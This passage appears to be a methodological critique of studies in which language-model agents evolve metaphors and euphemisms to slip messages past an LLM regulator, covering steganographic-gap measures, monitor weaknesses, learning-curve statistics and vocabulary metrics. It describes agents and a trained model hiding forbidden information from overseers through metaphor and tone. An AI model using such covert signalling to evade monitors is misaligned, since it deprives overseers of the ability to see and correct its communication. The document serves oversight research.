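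The participants in each simulation run on the same model, and the regulator often runs on a different one. A message might therefore be easy for the receiver to understand but obscure to the regulator, even without any agreement between the participants. This weakens the conclusion that the regulator could have understood everything the receiver did. It doesn't affect the argument about an outside reader that uses the participants' own model.

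This complication doesn't arise for GPT-3.5 in 2024 or gpt-4o-mini in 2025, because the regulator ran on the same model as the participants. When these participants understood each other, shared associations can't explain why the regulator let the dialogue pass. The remaining possible explanations are memory, background knowledge and the regulator's decision about what the rule covers.

People can sometimes decode a model's deliberately opaque descriptions, even though they don't share its associations. Fifteen people who tried to match such descriptions by GPT-4o to flags succeeded 31% of the time, three times the rate of guessing. They succeeded 85% of the time when the descriptions were in ordinary language.

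A regulator that is less capable than the participants may be unable to interpret a message that a more capable reader would easily understand. That doesn't make the message hidden from outsiders in general, so any measure of whether a message is hidden has to specify which outsiders count.

The argument is most convincing for early rounds and for an outside reader with the participants' model and background. It weakens as private memory accumulates. Comparing the receiver's understanding with an outsider's would show whether that memory matters.

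### Usable information

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind. Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks innocent. The usual definitions compare a suspicious text with a known distribution of innocent texts, but nobody has a reliable one for the reasoning of language models. Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much the same text helps different readers do a task.

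Their starting point is usable information, which builds on earlier work by Xu and colleagues. A message in French contains information, but none that is usable by a reader who knows only English. Let *Y* be the target information, *X* what the reader is told in any case, and *Z* the message. The best average scores that a reader can achieve without and with the message are

*U*(*Y* | *X*) = max *E*[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*))]

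*U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = max *E*[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*, *Z*))].

Here *d* is a way of turning what the reader sees into an answer, *u* is the score for that answer, and *E* is the average over many cases. The maximum covers every *d* of which this reader is capable. Usable information is the improvement that comes from seeing the message:

*I* = *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*(*Y* | *X*).

Anwar and colleagues calculate this for the receiver and for an outside reader, whom they call the sentinel. The difference is the steganographic gap:

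gap = *I*(receiver) − *I*(outside reader).

Dividing by the receiver's usable information gives the share that is closed to the outsider:

closed share = gap / *I*(receiver) = 1 − *I*(outside reader) / *I*(receiver).

Suppose a buyer wants one of three animals, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. After reading the dialogue, the receiver names the right animal in 80% of cases and an outside reader does so in 70%, which are gains of 47 and 37 percentage points over guessing. The gap is 10 points, so the outside reader misses about a fifth (10/47 = 0.21) of the information the receiver could use. Even if the regulator had flagged none of these dialogues, it would be wrong to call their content hidden, because the outside reader could use most of it.

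Detecting a gap of this size requires a fairly large sample. If each reader interpreted 100 separate dialogues, the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 22 points, so there might be no gap. With 500 dialogues each, it would run from about 5 to 15. Having both readers interpret the same dialogues would usually narrow the interval further.

The same calculation applies to the image experiment. On the flags, the GPT-4o receiver with the sender's scheme scored 88 points above guessing, and the well-informed outsider, which had only its own scheme, scored 61 points above. The outsider therefore missed about 31% of the usable information, while the uninformed overseer missed 51%. With the geometric objects, the outsider missed 39% and the overseer 80%. An experimenter who tested only the uninformed overseer would have concluded that most of the content was hidden, even though much of it was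 available to a reader who understood the task.

### Why the measure uses gains

The formulas compare how much each reader improves with the dialogue, so each reader needs its own baseline. If a receiver in the 2024 number game remembered its partner's number from an earlier round, comparing only its final answer with an outside reader's would make the dialogue look like a secret code. But if researchers measured the receiver's baseline with its memory in place, they would find that the dialogue hardly improved its answer.

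A closed share is unreliable when the receiver gains very little, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It can also be negative, as it was in one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its summary. The model learned to convey a forbidden cue through the tone of its summaries. An untrained copy that read the same summaries predicted the decisions with 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model. The untrained copy had started from a lower baseline, so it gained about 22 points from the summaries while the trained model gained 11, which made the closed share −1.

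The model was using a scheme, but any capable reader could follow it. This is probably the closest parallel to the parrot in the pet trade. Tone and metaphor can convey what a rule forbids people to state, even though anyone looking for the meaning can find it. An open scheme may later become private, however. Anwar and colleagues point out that an earlier loan experiment by other researchers ran for much longer, and its model eventually moved from a public scheme to a private one. That change came from training, which the participants in the simulated dialogues don't undergo.

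### Choosing the reader and the task

Anwar and colleagues checked their measure on cases where they knew how much the outside reader could decode. The closed share was close to zero when both readers were identical, and rose towards 1 as more of the text became unreadable to the outside reader. In a task of tracking a tossed coin, it was 0.92 for an outside reader with no knowledge of the receiver's scheme and 0.29 for one with partial knowledge. Giving the outside reader more time to reason reduced the gap.

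These results support the measure but also show how much it depends on the reader. A weak outside reader can create a large gap even when the sender isn't trying to hide anything. It can also create a negative gap, because a reader who does badly without the message may have more to gain from it. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outside readers of different ability. A gap that persists with highly capable readers is better evidence of hiding than one that appears only with a weak reader.

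How much an outside reader recovers from a message depends on more than the reader's general ability. In one test by Anwar and colleagues, readers based on GPT-4.1 recovered more from the messages of a specially trained GPT-4.1 than readers based on the newer GPT-5 did. The researchers suggest this may be because models in the same family share tendencies, or because the newer models have stricter safeguards. A researcher who picks the newest model as the outside reader could therefore overestimate how much is hidden.

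Experiments can also underestimate a reader's ability. The formulas use the reader's best possible score, but experiments measure only its score with a particular prompt. In another loan test, an outside reader was right only 48% of the time, 52 points behind the receiver. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, it was right 65% of the time and the gap shrank to 35 points, so a third of the apparent secrecy had come from an unfamiliar writing style.

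The gap also depends on the question asked. Anwar and colleagues partly encoded some written reasoning and asked two questions about it. Outside readers could still use the text to solve the original problem, so the gap was near zero. They were much worse at telling whether the text mentioned that its writer was being tested, so that gap was large. For the pet trade, researchers should therefore calculate separate gaps for the animal, the currency, the time and the place. Averaging the four could obscure the difference between an easily identified animal and a well-hidden meeting place.

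A text with a gap of zero may still contain hidden information that is irrelevant to the question, such as a watermark identifying the model that wrote it. Anwar and colleagues also prove that a message can have no gap when the test leaves out a fact the receiver needs to use the message, and a positive gap once the readers have that fact. The test should therefore reproduce the conditions under which the receiver normally reads. If researchers interview a fresh copy without the receiver's memory, they could remove the convention they are looking for.

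### Swapping the target

Accuracy can also mislead when a reader tends to favour one answer. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) uses a stricter score for a game in which a sender describes two words and an isolated receiver has to identify the target. The game runs twice for each pair, with the words in the same order but the target swapped. The pair counts as a success only if the receiver is right both times.

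A receiver that guesses at random succeeds on a quarter of the pairs (½ × ½). One that always picks the first word, or always prefers a particular word, is right once and wrong once in each pair, so it scores zero. Ordinary accuracy would be 50% for both receivers.

The stricter score also distinguishes between receivers that do better than chance. Suppose two receivers each understand 60% of the pairs. One guesses at random on the rest, and the other always picks a favourite word. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a swapped-target score of 70% and the second 60%. A score below 25% may indicate a fixed preference, but it could also reflect unfinished attempts, which Shirnin and Kudelya count as failures.

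Copies of the same model generally coordinated better than models from different families. This is further evidence that shared associations can help a receiver who has no private agreement with the sender.

In one version of Shirnin and Kudelya's score, an attempt also fails if an inspector flags it. The inspector is a model that isn't told about the game and checks only for giveaways that a casual reader would notice. They caution that passing this check doesn't make a message undetectable. The filtered score measures how often a message was understood and not flagged, so it can't show whether the message was hidden from a reader who was actively looking for it.

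The method would extend easily to the pet trade. Researchers could run the same situation three times, once for each animal, and count a success only when the reader names all three correctly. A reader guessing at random would succeed about once in 27 attempts, and one who always answered "parrot" would never succeed. Scoring both the receiver and the outside reader this way would reduce the risk of mistaking a difference in their favourite answers for a difference in understanding.

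### An outside-reader test for the simulations

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, prove that an auditor who sees messages and actions, but not the private facts behind each message, often can't determine how much the messages reveal. Researchers who run a simulation have those facts, because they assigned the secrets themselves. As with the message swaps, they could reuse saved dialogues, this time putting the interview question to four readers:

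| Reader | Model | Background on the game | Receiver's private memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's model, uninformed | Regulator's | Only the question and possible answers | No |
| Regulator's model, informed | Regulator's | Full | No |
| Participants' model, informed | Participants' | Full | No |
| Receiver | Participants' | Full | Yes |

If the regulator's model, without the background, interpreted the messages as well as the receiver did, the regulator could have understood them but didn't flag them. If the model improved when given the full background, that would mean it had lacked context. If the participants' model then did even better, its advantage would come from its ability or its associations. The results would point to something private between the participants only if the receiver still did better than both models.

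The researchers should run the comparison for early and late rounds. In the first round, the receiver has no memory of earlier dialogues, so an informed outsider using the same model should do almost as well. If the receiver does much better than the outsider by the 50th round, the pair has probably developed a private convention. The researchers could confirm this by giving the outsider a copy of the receiver's memory. If the outsider then did as well as the receiver, the key to the convention would be somewhere in that text, and the researchers could look for it there.

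## What counts as language evolving

Cai and colleagues take the term "language evolution" from linguistics, where it refers to how languages adapt over time to social, cultural and technological influences. The evolution in their simulations is much narrower, because only each participant's written strategies and log of flagged passages change. The models' weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed.

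In 2024 they compared this with evolutionary computing, in which a program improves a set of candidate solutions over many generations. The regulator supplies the pressure to adapt, strategies based on past failures form each new generation, and the randomness of a model's output acts as mutation. The 2024 version had no explicit score for how good a strategy is (a fitness function), which they found hard to define. They added one in 2025.

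Under a strict definition, strategies evolve when feedback changes them in a way that makes later dialogues more successful than they would otherwise have been. Showing this requires a lasting improvement and evidence that the feedback caused it. Revised strategies alone are not enough, because a model told to rewrite its strategies will nearly always produce something different.

Even this is less than inventing a language. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) define emergent language as communication that artificial agents develop by interacting, without anyone explicitly programming it. Cai and colleagues' participants start out fluent in Chinese or English, so most of their words' meanings are settled before the first round. In the 2024 number game they began using indirect expressions early, which suggests that they could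 already hint.

### Conventions between two partners

People who repeatedly describe the same object to each other tend to shorten the description. "The one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call the partners' temporary agreement on how to describe the object a conceptual pact.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) looked for pacts between agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5. It compared 45 pairs of agents with 42 pairs of people in a game of describing abstract shapes. The people needed 3.9 turns per correct guess in their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session. The agents needed about 2.0 throughout, because they gave exhaustive descriptions from the start.

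The agents also shared a lot of vocabulary with their partners. To find out whether this came from their shared history, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by combining rounds in which agents from different pairs had described the same shape. About 98% of the agents' turns contained shared wording in both the real and the artificial pairs. Among people, the odds of shared wording were nearly seven times higher in real pairs. The agents' turns were so long that some overlap was almost inevitable, so this measure could have missed a weak pact. But the result shows that two copies of a model can sound alike without having learned anything from each other. So if both participants in a password game favour images of the moon, that alone is not evidence that they have formed a convention.

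Agents with fixed weights can form a convention using words that had no meaning beforehand. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), one copy of gpt-5.4-mini sent strings of arbitrary letters to another, which had to pick the right object out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The agents could adapt only through their record of recent rounds and, in some versions, private notes. In one version with rewritable notes, accuracy rose from 55% in the first 50 rounds to 77% in rounds 101 to 150, then fell to 65%.

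Judging from the notes, the fall may have happened because the sender kept reassigning strings to different objects, which made the receiver's experience useless. Talebirad and colleagues call this convention drift. With only three runs, the fall could also be chance, but the mechanism is relevant to any simulation in which agents keep rewriting their strategies, because constant revision can destroy an understanding as well as build one.

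### Change that spreads through a population

A word becomes part of a community's language when people adopt it from others and pass it on. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) simulated this with 24 agents. Randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters and earned points if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and didn't know that a larger group existed. With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on a letter by about round 15. Different runs settled on different letters, but some letters won more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no preference.

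A convention can also spread by replacing an older one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a run in which six agents that always used a rival name converted a population of 24 within 162 interactions. The program recorded who spoke to whom, so the researchers could trace the change from agent to agent. They chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

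Neither of Cai and colleagues' studies has evidence of this kind. The number game, the password game and the pet trade each involve a single pair. The researchers acknowledge that the strategies in their 2025 study never undergo the long spread across communities that shapes real slang. The 2024 forum had four participants, but the researchers didn't measure whether one adopted another's expressions.

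*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for a norm in a group of agents. Behaviour must become more uniform, the agents' reactions to each other must sustain it, and repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to settle on different behaviour. If every agent separately learns the best response to a fixed environment, the result is not a norm. The simulated regulator is part of such an environment. If all 15 pairs in the 2025 study ended up with the same kind of metaphor, the most likely explanation would be the regulator's blind spots or the model's tendencies, since the pairs never interacted with each other.

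Researchers also dispute how much language-model agents discover for themselves. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the letter-matching game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was the best move. The agents might therefore be reproducing research findings from their training data.

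Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models identified the task as a two-player game. If agents had stuck with their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. This is a good answer for populations, but a weaker one for experiments with a single pair, where repeating whatever worked is enough. Models' training data also includes a great deal about euphemism and censorship. Feedback may therefore prompt Cai and colleagues' participants to use devices they already know, which would count as evolving strategies but not as inventing new language.

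### The learning curves

The 2025 curves for turns and accuracy both rise, but not steadily. In the password game, most models peak near round 20, then dip and recover. In the pet trade, the learning trend is clearest in the first ten rounds, and DeepSeek V2 overtakes GPT-4o in later rounds as GPT-4o's accuracy falls.

Cai and colleagues attribute the ups and downs to the design of the simulation, which keeps exploring new strategies and doesn't settle on a dominant one. That would explain why a single trial fluctuates, but if each pair explored at its own pace, the dips would come at different times and mostly cancel out in an average of 15 trials. If several models really do dip near the same round, that suggests a shared cause. One possible cause is that the program condenses the log of flagged passages once the log exceeds a certain length. Pairs that fail at similar rates would reach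 that length at similar times, and the summary might omit something useful. This guess could be tested with a record of when each log was condensed.

GPT-4o's late decline in the pet trade is harder to reconcile with steady improvement. It might be chance, or the participants might have replaced good strategies with worse ones, much as Talebirad and colleagues' senders spoiled a working code.

Cai and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. Using GPT-4o and gpt-4o-mini, they compared the genetic algorithm with their 2024 method of updating strategies. The older method may have performed slightly better early on, but the genetic algorithm performed clearly better after about round 35. They conclude that the genetic algorithm adapts better in the long term.

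"Long term" means the last 15 rounds of each trial, so we don't know whether the lead would have lasted. Participants received feedback under both methods, so the ablation could at most show that one way of using feedback is better than another. It can't show how much either method improves on no feedback.

### How noisy the curves are

Each point on a 2025 curve is an average of 15 dialogues, one from each trial. At the completion rate of 12% estimated for GPT-4o in the password game, that means about two completed dialogues per round. The standard error, which measures how far an observed rate typically strays from the true one, is

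√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 15) ≈ 0.084,

or about 8 percentage points. In about one round in seven, none of the 15 trials would complete.

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from −4% to 28%. A completion rate can't be negative, and when no trial succeeds the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data and found that even with 100 observations, they contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For samples below a few hundred, they recommend Bayesian intervals or Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval. For two completions out of 15, Wilson's interval runs from 4% to 38%.

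Noise of this size can easily produce a peak. Suppose participants never improve and always have a 12% chance of completing a round. Over 50 rounds, there is about a 74% chance that at least one round has five or more completions, an observed success rate of 33% or higher. Smoothing the curve makes such a peak lower but also broader, so a few lucky rounds can look like a phase of learning. The 2024 curves are smoothed, and the paper doesn't state how many independent runs they combine.

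The curves for turns are somewhat more informative, because a dialogue that fails on its fourth turn scores higher than one that fails on its first. If the chance of passing each check is constant, GPT-4o's average of 1.7 turns per round in the password game has a standard error of about 0.45. A difference of half a turn between two rounds could therefore easily arise by chance.

DeepSeek V2's late lead in the pet trade may depend on very few dialogues. Its estimated completion rate was 7% over the whole trial, or about one completed dialogue per round across the 15 trials. One more success can raise a round's average accuracy score by up to 0.07. The lead lasted for several rounds, which is better evidence than one high point, but successive rounds of a trial are not independent.

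### Why the trial is the unit of analysis

Because the rounds of a trial build on each other, 40 good rounds that follow from one discovery are not 40 separate successes. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of rounds, *m* the number of rounds per trial, and *ρ* the correlation between rounds of the same trial. If *ρ* is 0.1, one model's 750 rounds in one of the 2025 games are worth about 127 independent rounds. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 29. The formula assumes that all rounds of a trial are equally correlated, whereas neighbouring rounds are probably more alike than distant ones, but the loss of information can clearly be large.

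Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of one model remain independent after talking to each other. Groups of eight copies of a Qwen3 model spent 30 rounds discussing a budget. Afterwards, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had changed more than those of copies that had received the same briefing but hadn't interacted. Zheng and colleagues therefore count each group as one observation. In their data, treating the eight agents as independent would have overstated the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. The two participants' accuracy scores in the password game come from the same conversation, so they should also be counted as one observation.

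Even separate runs can have too much in common to support a general conclusion. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions converge, covers 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed, but some share the same simulated population. Its statistical tests therefore show that the result is consistent across those combinations, but don't establish that it holds more widely. Similarly, Cai and colleagues' 15 trials are independent repetitions of one set-up, with one regulator and one rule per game. More trials would make the curves more precise but wouldn't show that participants would also learn under another rule.

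The differences between trials are worth publishing too. When Talebirad and colleagues gave their agents exactly eight possible messages for eight objects, most runs either succeeded or stalled at a much lower level, so the average accuracy of 54% described a typical run poorly. A smooth average curve in the password game could likewise hide a few pairs that suddenly found a good strategy and many that never did. Plotting all 15 trials separately would show whether this happened.

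### Comparing whole curves

Cai and colleagues call the improvement over the rounds significant without testing it formally, but their data might well support a test. The simplest approach is to reduce each trial to one number, such as its completion rate in the last ten rounds minus its rate in the first ten. If nothing changes during a trial, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive. Researchers can therefore flip the signs of the 15 differences in all 32,768 possible ways and count how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

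Such a test could detect a fairly modest rise. Suppose the completion rate goes from 5% in the first ten rounds to 19% in the last ten. The standard error of the 14-point difference is about 4 points if the rounds are independent, and about 5 if rounds within each block have a correlation of 0.1. Fifteen trials might therefore be enough to show that participants improve, even though any single round provides little evidence.

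To compare two models or two methods, researchers can shuffle the labels of whole trials. They pool the 30 curves, divide them at random into two groups of 15, and record the largest gap between the two average curves at any round. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling whole trials keeps each trial's rounds together, and using the largest gap accounts for having 50 rounds in which to find a striking difference. Zheng and colleagues used shuffling tests of this type, with a single score for each run. With only three runs per group, the smallest *p*-value such a two-sided test can produce is 0.10, but 15 trials per group are ample.

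The ablation needs extra care because Cai and colleagues identified round 35 from the curves. Curves from two equally good methods will still separate somewhere. A fair test would find the largest late lead in each shuffled data set and compare the real lead with those.

### Controls for learning

A significant rise would show that something changed during the trials, but not that feedback caused it or what the participants learned. Five controls would help to answer those questions:

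| Control | Change to the experiment | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Participants never learn of flags or of their partner's guesses | If they improve just as much, feedback isn't the cause |
| Irrelevant feedback | Participants receive the same amount of feedback, but about an unrelated rule | If they improve just as much, the content of the feedback doesn't matter |
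| New partner | After round 50, participants from different trials are paired and keep their strategies | If accuracy drops, the original pair relied on a private convention |
| New regulator | A different model enforces the same rule | If completion drops, the strategies may be tuned to the first regulator |
| New target information | Participants must convey something of a kind they haven't met before | If accuracy drops, they learned to convey particular items |

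Participants without feedback should still hold 50 rounds of dialogue and rewrite their strategies after each one, because writing at length can evidently change a model's later answers even when nobody responds. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, some agents wrote alone, using as many model calls as the agents that talked to each other. Those writing alone also changed their questionnaire answers, by about three-quarters of the extra amount seen in the agents that talked. The program should also let flagged dialogues continue in this condition, because interrupting them would reveal the flag.

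Irrelevant feedback has to be based on a different rule, because flagged passages from another pair playing the same game would still contain useful information about the regulator. Those passages would make a good additional test, though. If participants learned as much from another pair's mistakes as from their own, they would mainly be learning about the regulator rather than about each other.

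A simulation allows a better new-partner test than the one Wang and colleagues used, because they could only recombine conversations that had already taken place. In a simulation, researchers can copy the participants' written memory and start a real dialogue between strangers. The swapped pairs need a comparison group of original pairs that play the same number of extra rounds.

Drawing targets at random doesn't ensure that the target information is new. The 2025 games draw targets every round, but the pet trade has only three animals, so participants describe each of them many times. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) had 151 pairs of people describe a set of abstract shapes to each other, and tested them before and after on shapes they hadn't discussed. Testing participants on an unfamiliar animal at the start and end of a trial could improve the pet trade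 in the same way.

Researchers could also use the same saved text to check the learning curves directly, by testing the participants' strategies from rounds 1, 20, 30 and 50 of every trial in fresh dialogues, with no further updates. With 200 dialogues for each stage, the standard error for a 12% completion rate would fall from 8 percentage points to about 2, ignoring differences between trials. If the strategies from round 20 did better than those from round 30, the peak in the password game would be real.

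## Which strategies the agents adopt and how to classify them

Cai and colleagues describe similar strategies in both studies. The participants mostly used metaphor, analogy and indirect description. They kept to ordinary language and rarely invented code words. The researchers published no counts, so "mostly" and "rarely" are impressions.

### From literal statements to metaphor

In 2024, participants used the most abstract language in the number game. They turned to indirect expressions in the first few turns, and their hints took a lot of context to decode. The pet-trade metaphors were closer to real objects. For instance, one buyer described a lizard as a "unique gem" that basks under a warm light and blends into its surroundings.

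In the forum, GPT-4 began with literal statements and then moved to metaphor, personification and analogy, though this took noticeably more turns than in the other scenarios. In one post, it wrote about how a skilled navigator charts a course through unfamiliar waters. GPT-3.5 remained literal.

Cai and colleagues conclude that agents develop abstract language more readily for simple, universal concepts than for specialised topics. But the information the agents had to convey may explain much of the difference. A number has no feathers or voice to describe, as a parrot does, so any hint at it has to be fairly abstract. In the forum, the participants' stances had to be clear to outside judges, which favours plain wording.

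GPT-3.5 was capable of metaphor despite its literal forum posts, since it produced both the published seesaw and canvas examples. Metaphor may have been less necessary in the forum, where avoiding direct references to the treated water was enough to get more posts accepted. The forum averages also cover only ten rounds, which may have been too few, since GPT-3.5 took about 25 to evade the regulator reliably in the pet trade.

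The 2025 participants also relied on analogies and implicit references. The published examples closest to code words are "tropical chatterbird" for a parrot and "Rising Sun coins" for Japanese yen. "Chatterbird" is a new word, but a reader can guess its meaning from its parts. It could count as an invented code word or a euphemism, depending on the definition, and the finding that code words were rare also depends on that definition.

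### Explanations for the ordinary language

Cai and colleagues mainly blame the models' training. They think fine-tuning on human preferences pushes chatbots towards a standard, safe style, and add that the training data may contain too few examples of the covert language that particular communities use.

There is good evidence that people's preferences favour conventional text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to consider the more predictable response more helpful. In their model of preference training, the probability of a response *y* becomes proportional to

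*π*(*y*)^*γ* × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α* / *β*.

Here *π*(*y*) is the probability before this training, *r* is the response's real usefulness, *α* is the strength of the raters' bias, and *β* determines how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. When two responses are equally useful, only the first factor affects their relative probability. If a model was nine times as likely to use a familiar metaphor as to coin a word before this training, and *γ* is 2, it is 81 times as likely to do so afterwards. The coined word's share falls from 10% to about 1%.

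Preference training may not be the main cause, though. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through successive training stages and had each version write short stories. By the end of training, the stories were about 8% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) in one family and 24% in the other, as measured by a model from the opposite family. Nearly all of this drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. The stories were in English and weren't meant to conceal anything, so the result may not carry over to GPT-4o's Chinese dialogues.

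The instructions are a simpler explanation. The 2025 prompts call for reusable strategies, natural communication and fluent messages. A code word for "cat" doesn't fit any of these requirements well, and it would be useless at first because the participants have no private channel in which to explain it. Even a person who is good at inventing slang might prefer metaphor under these conditions.

Training doesn't prevent models from using codes when a task calls for them. In Talebirad and colleagues' experiment, agents gave meanings to arbitrary strings of letters when they had no other way to communicate. Rerunning the password game with prompts that don't mention style would help show whether code words were rare because of training or because of the style instructions. If code words were still rare, the instructions would be a less likely cause.

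### Word entropy and the share of distinct words

The 2025 study also has two numerical measures of language. The first is word entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its use evenly over many different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the text that consists of token *i*. The second, Distinct-1, is the number of different tokens divided by the total number. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, illustrate the difference with strings of ten words drawn from a two-word language. A string with five of each word and a string with one of one and nine of the other both have a distinct share of 0.2, but the entropy of the first is about twice as high.

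Cai and colleagues report these figures:

| Participant model | Password game: turns | Entropy | Distinct-1 | Pet trade: turns | Entropy | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 7.103 | 0.484 | 136.2 | 6.856 | 0.471 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 75.5 | 6.998 | 0.354 | 74.4 | 6.595 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 59.7 | 5.365 | 0.247 | 65.2 | 6.255 | 0.338 |
| qwen-turbo | 50.8 | 6.101 | 0.518 | 50.5 | 5.891 | 0.461 |

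Cai and colleagues write that GPT-4o had the highest Distinct-1 (the share of distinct words) in the password game, but their table shows that qwen-turbo's was higher. Qwen-turbo also lasted the fewest turns, while DeepSeek V2 lasted longer with less than half its Distinct-1. The researchers acknowledge that a varied vocabulary isn't enough to evade the regulator but maintain that it helps, which four models are too few to establish.

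Both measures also depend on text length. Every extra word adds to the total count, but only new words add to the distinct count, so Distinct-1 falls as a text gets longer. Entropy tends to rise, partly because a longer text has room for more different words. The entropy of a 100-token text can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, while that of a 200-token text can reach about 7.6 bits.

This could explain the most regular pattern in the table. In the pet trade, the models rank in the same order by entropy as by turns. Unpredictable language may have helped them evade the regulator, or longer dialogues may have produced more text and therefore higher entropy.

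Length could also account for qwen-turbo's lead in Distinct-1. According to Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text of length *L* is proportional to *L*^*β*. The distinct share is therefore proportional to *L*^(*β* − 1), which falls as the text gets longer if *β* is below 1. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found *β* between 0.53 and 0.61 in six collections of more than a billion words each. In short texts, *β* should be closer to 1 because fewer words have had a chance to recur.

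GPT-4o's password dialogues had 1.66 times as many turns as qwen-turbo's. If the amount of text grew in proportion, qwen-turbo's share at GPT-4o's length would be about 0.47 with a *β* of 0.8 and 0.42 with a *β* of 0.6, both below GPT-4o's 0.484. This calculation assumes that the researchers measured whole dialogues or trials, which the paper doesn't specify. If they measured single messages, message length would matter instead of the number of turns. The paper also doesn't define a token, which matters because written Chinese has no spaces and counting characters gives different results from counting words.

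Researchers can reduce the distortion by comparing samples of equal length, but the length they choose still matters. *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity in Multilingual NLP* (2024) ranked languages by their share of distinct words, and the ranking from 500-word samples correlated at only 0.84 with the ranking from the largest samples. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) avoids choosing a single length by comparing each story only with others of the same word count.

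A formula can also adjust for length. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, divide the number of distinct words *N* by the number expected in a random text of the same length:

adjusted share = *N* / (*V* × [1 − ((*V* − 1) / *V*)^*C*]),

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *C* the total number of words. On one collection of everyday dialogues, this raised the rank correlation with people's judgments of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62. The random text uses every word equally often, which no real text does, and on Twitter posts the adjusted score still fell with length.

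Even with a perfect correction, entropy and Distinct-1 would measure the variety of words rather than the variety of strategies. A participant who hints at every digit through a different season, flower or phase of the moon uses many words but only one kind of metaphor. Shuffling all the words in a dialogue would destroy its metaphors but leave both measures unchanged.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows that a model's vocabulary can become much more varied while its stories become more alike in meaning. The paper compares stories by a base model with stories by a version trained to reason. The length-adjusted share of distinct words rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which would make the trained model seem far more inventive by vocabulary alone, but a measure of how much the stories differed in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

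### The 40 reviewers

Cai and colleagues recruited 40 reviewers to find out whether the dialogues made sense to people. The reviewers' average age was about 27, three-quarters were men, 95% had at least a bachelor's degree, and none took part as a professional moderator. Each reviewer read five of the 20 successful GPT-4o dialogues from each scenario, in Chinese. This gave 200 ratings on each scale for each scenario, or about ten per dialogue.

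The reviewers scored every dialogue from 1 to 5 on five scales:

- Explicit understanding: how clear the surface meaning was.
- Implicit understanding: how easily a reader could grasp the unstated meaning.
- Realistic significance: how well the dialogue reflected real life.
- Regulatory avoidance: how subtle and effective it was at avoiding a flag.
- Strategy existence: how plausible it was that people would use such strategies.

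The averages were 3.4 or higher on most scales. The password game tended to score higher than the pet trade on realism and avoidance, with less variation. Besides the forced euphemisms in the pet trade, Cai and colleagues point to the growing use of obscure language on Chinese platforms, which may make reviewers more willing to accept it. A password dialogue about the moon and autumn leaves may also look like harmless chat, which would make it seem realistic and unlikely to be flagged.

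Cai and colleagues conclude that the strategies closely resemble real ones and that people generally understand them. The study doesn't support either claim very well.

The reviewers only rated their understanding, and people are poor judges of how well they have understood a text. In typical experiments, readers rate their comprehension of several texts and then take a test on each. Agreement between ratings and scores is usually measured with the Goodman-Kruskal gamma, which is 1 if the ratings always put the texts in the same order as the scores and 0 if the two are unrelated. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* gives an average of about 0.25 to 0.27 across studies, and *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites 0.27 for adults. At 0.27, if a reader rates one text above another and the test scores differ, the ratings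 are in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

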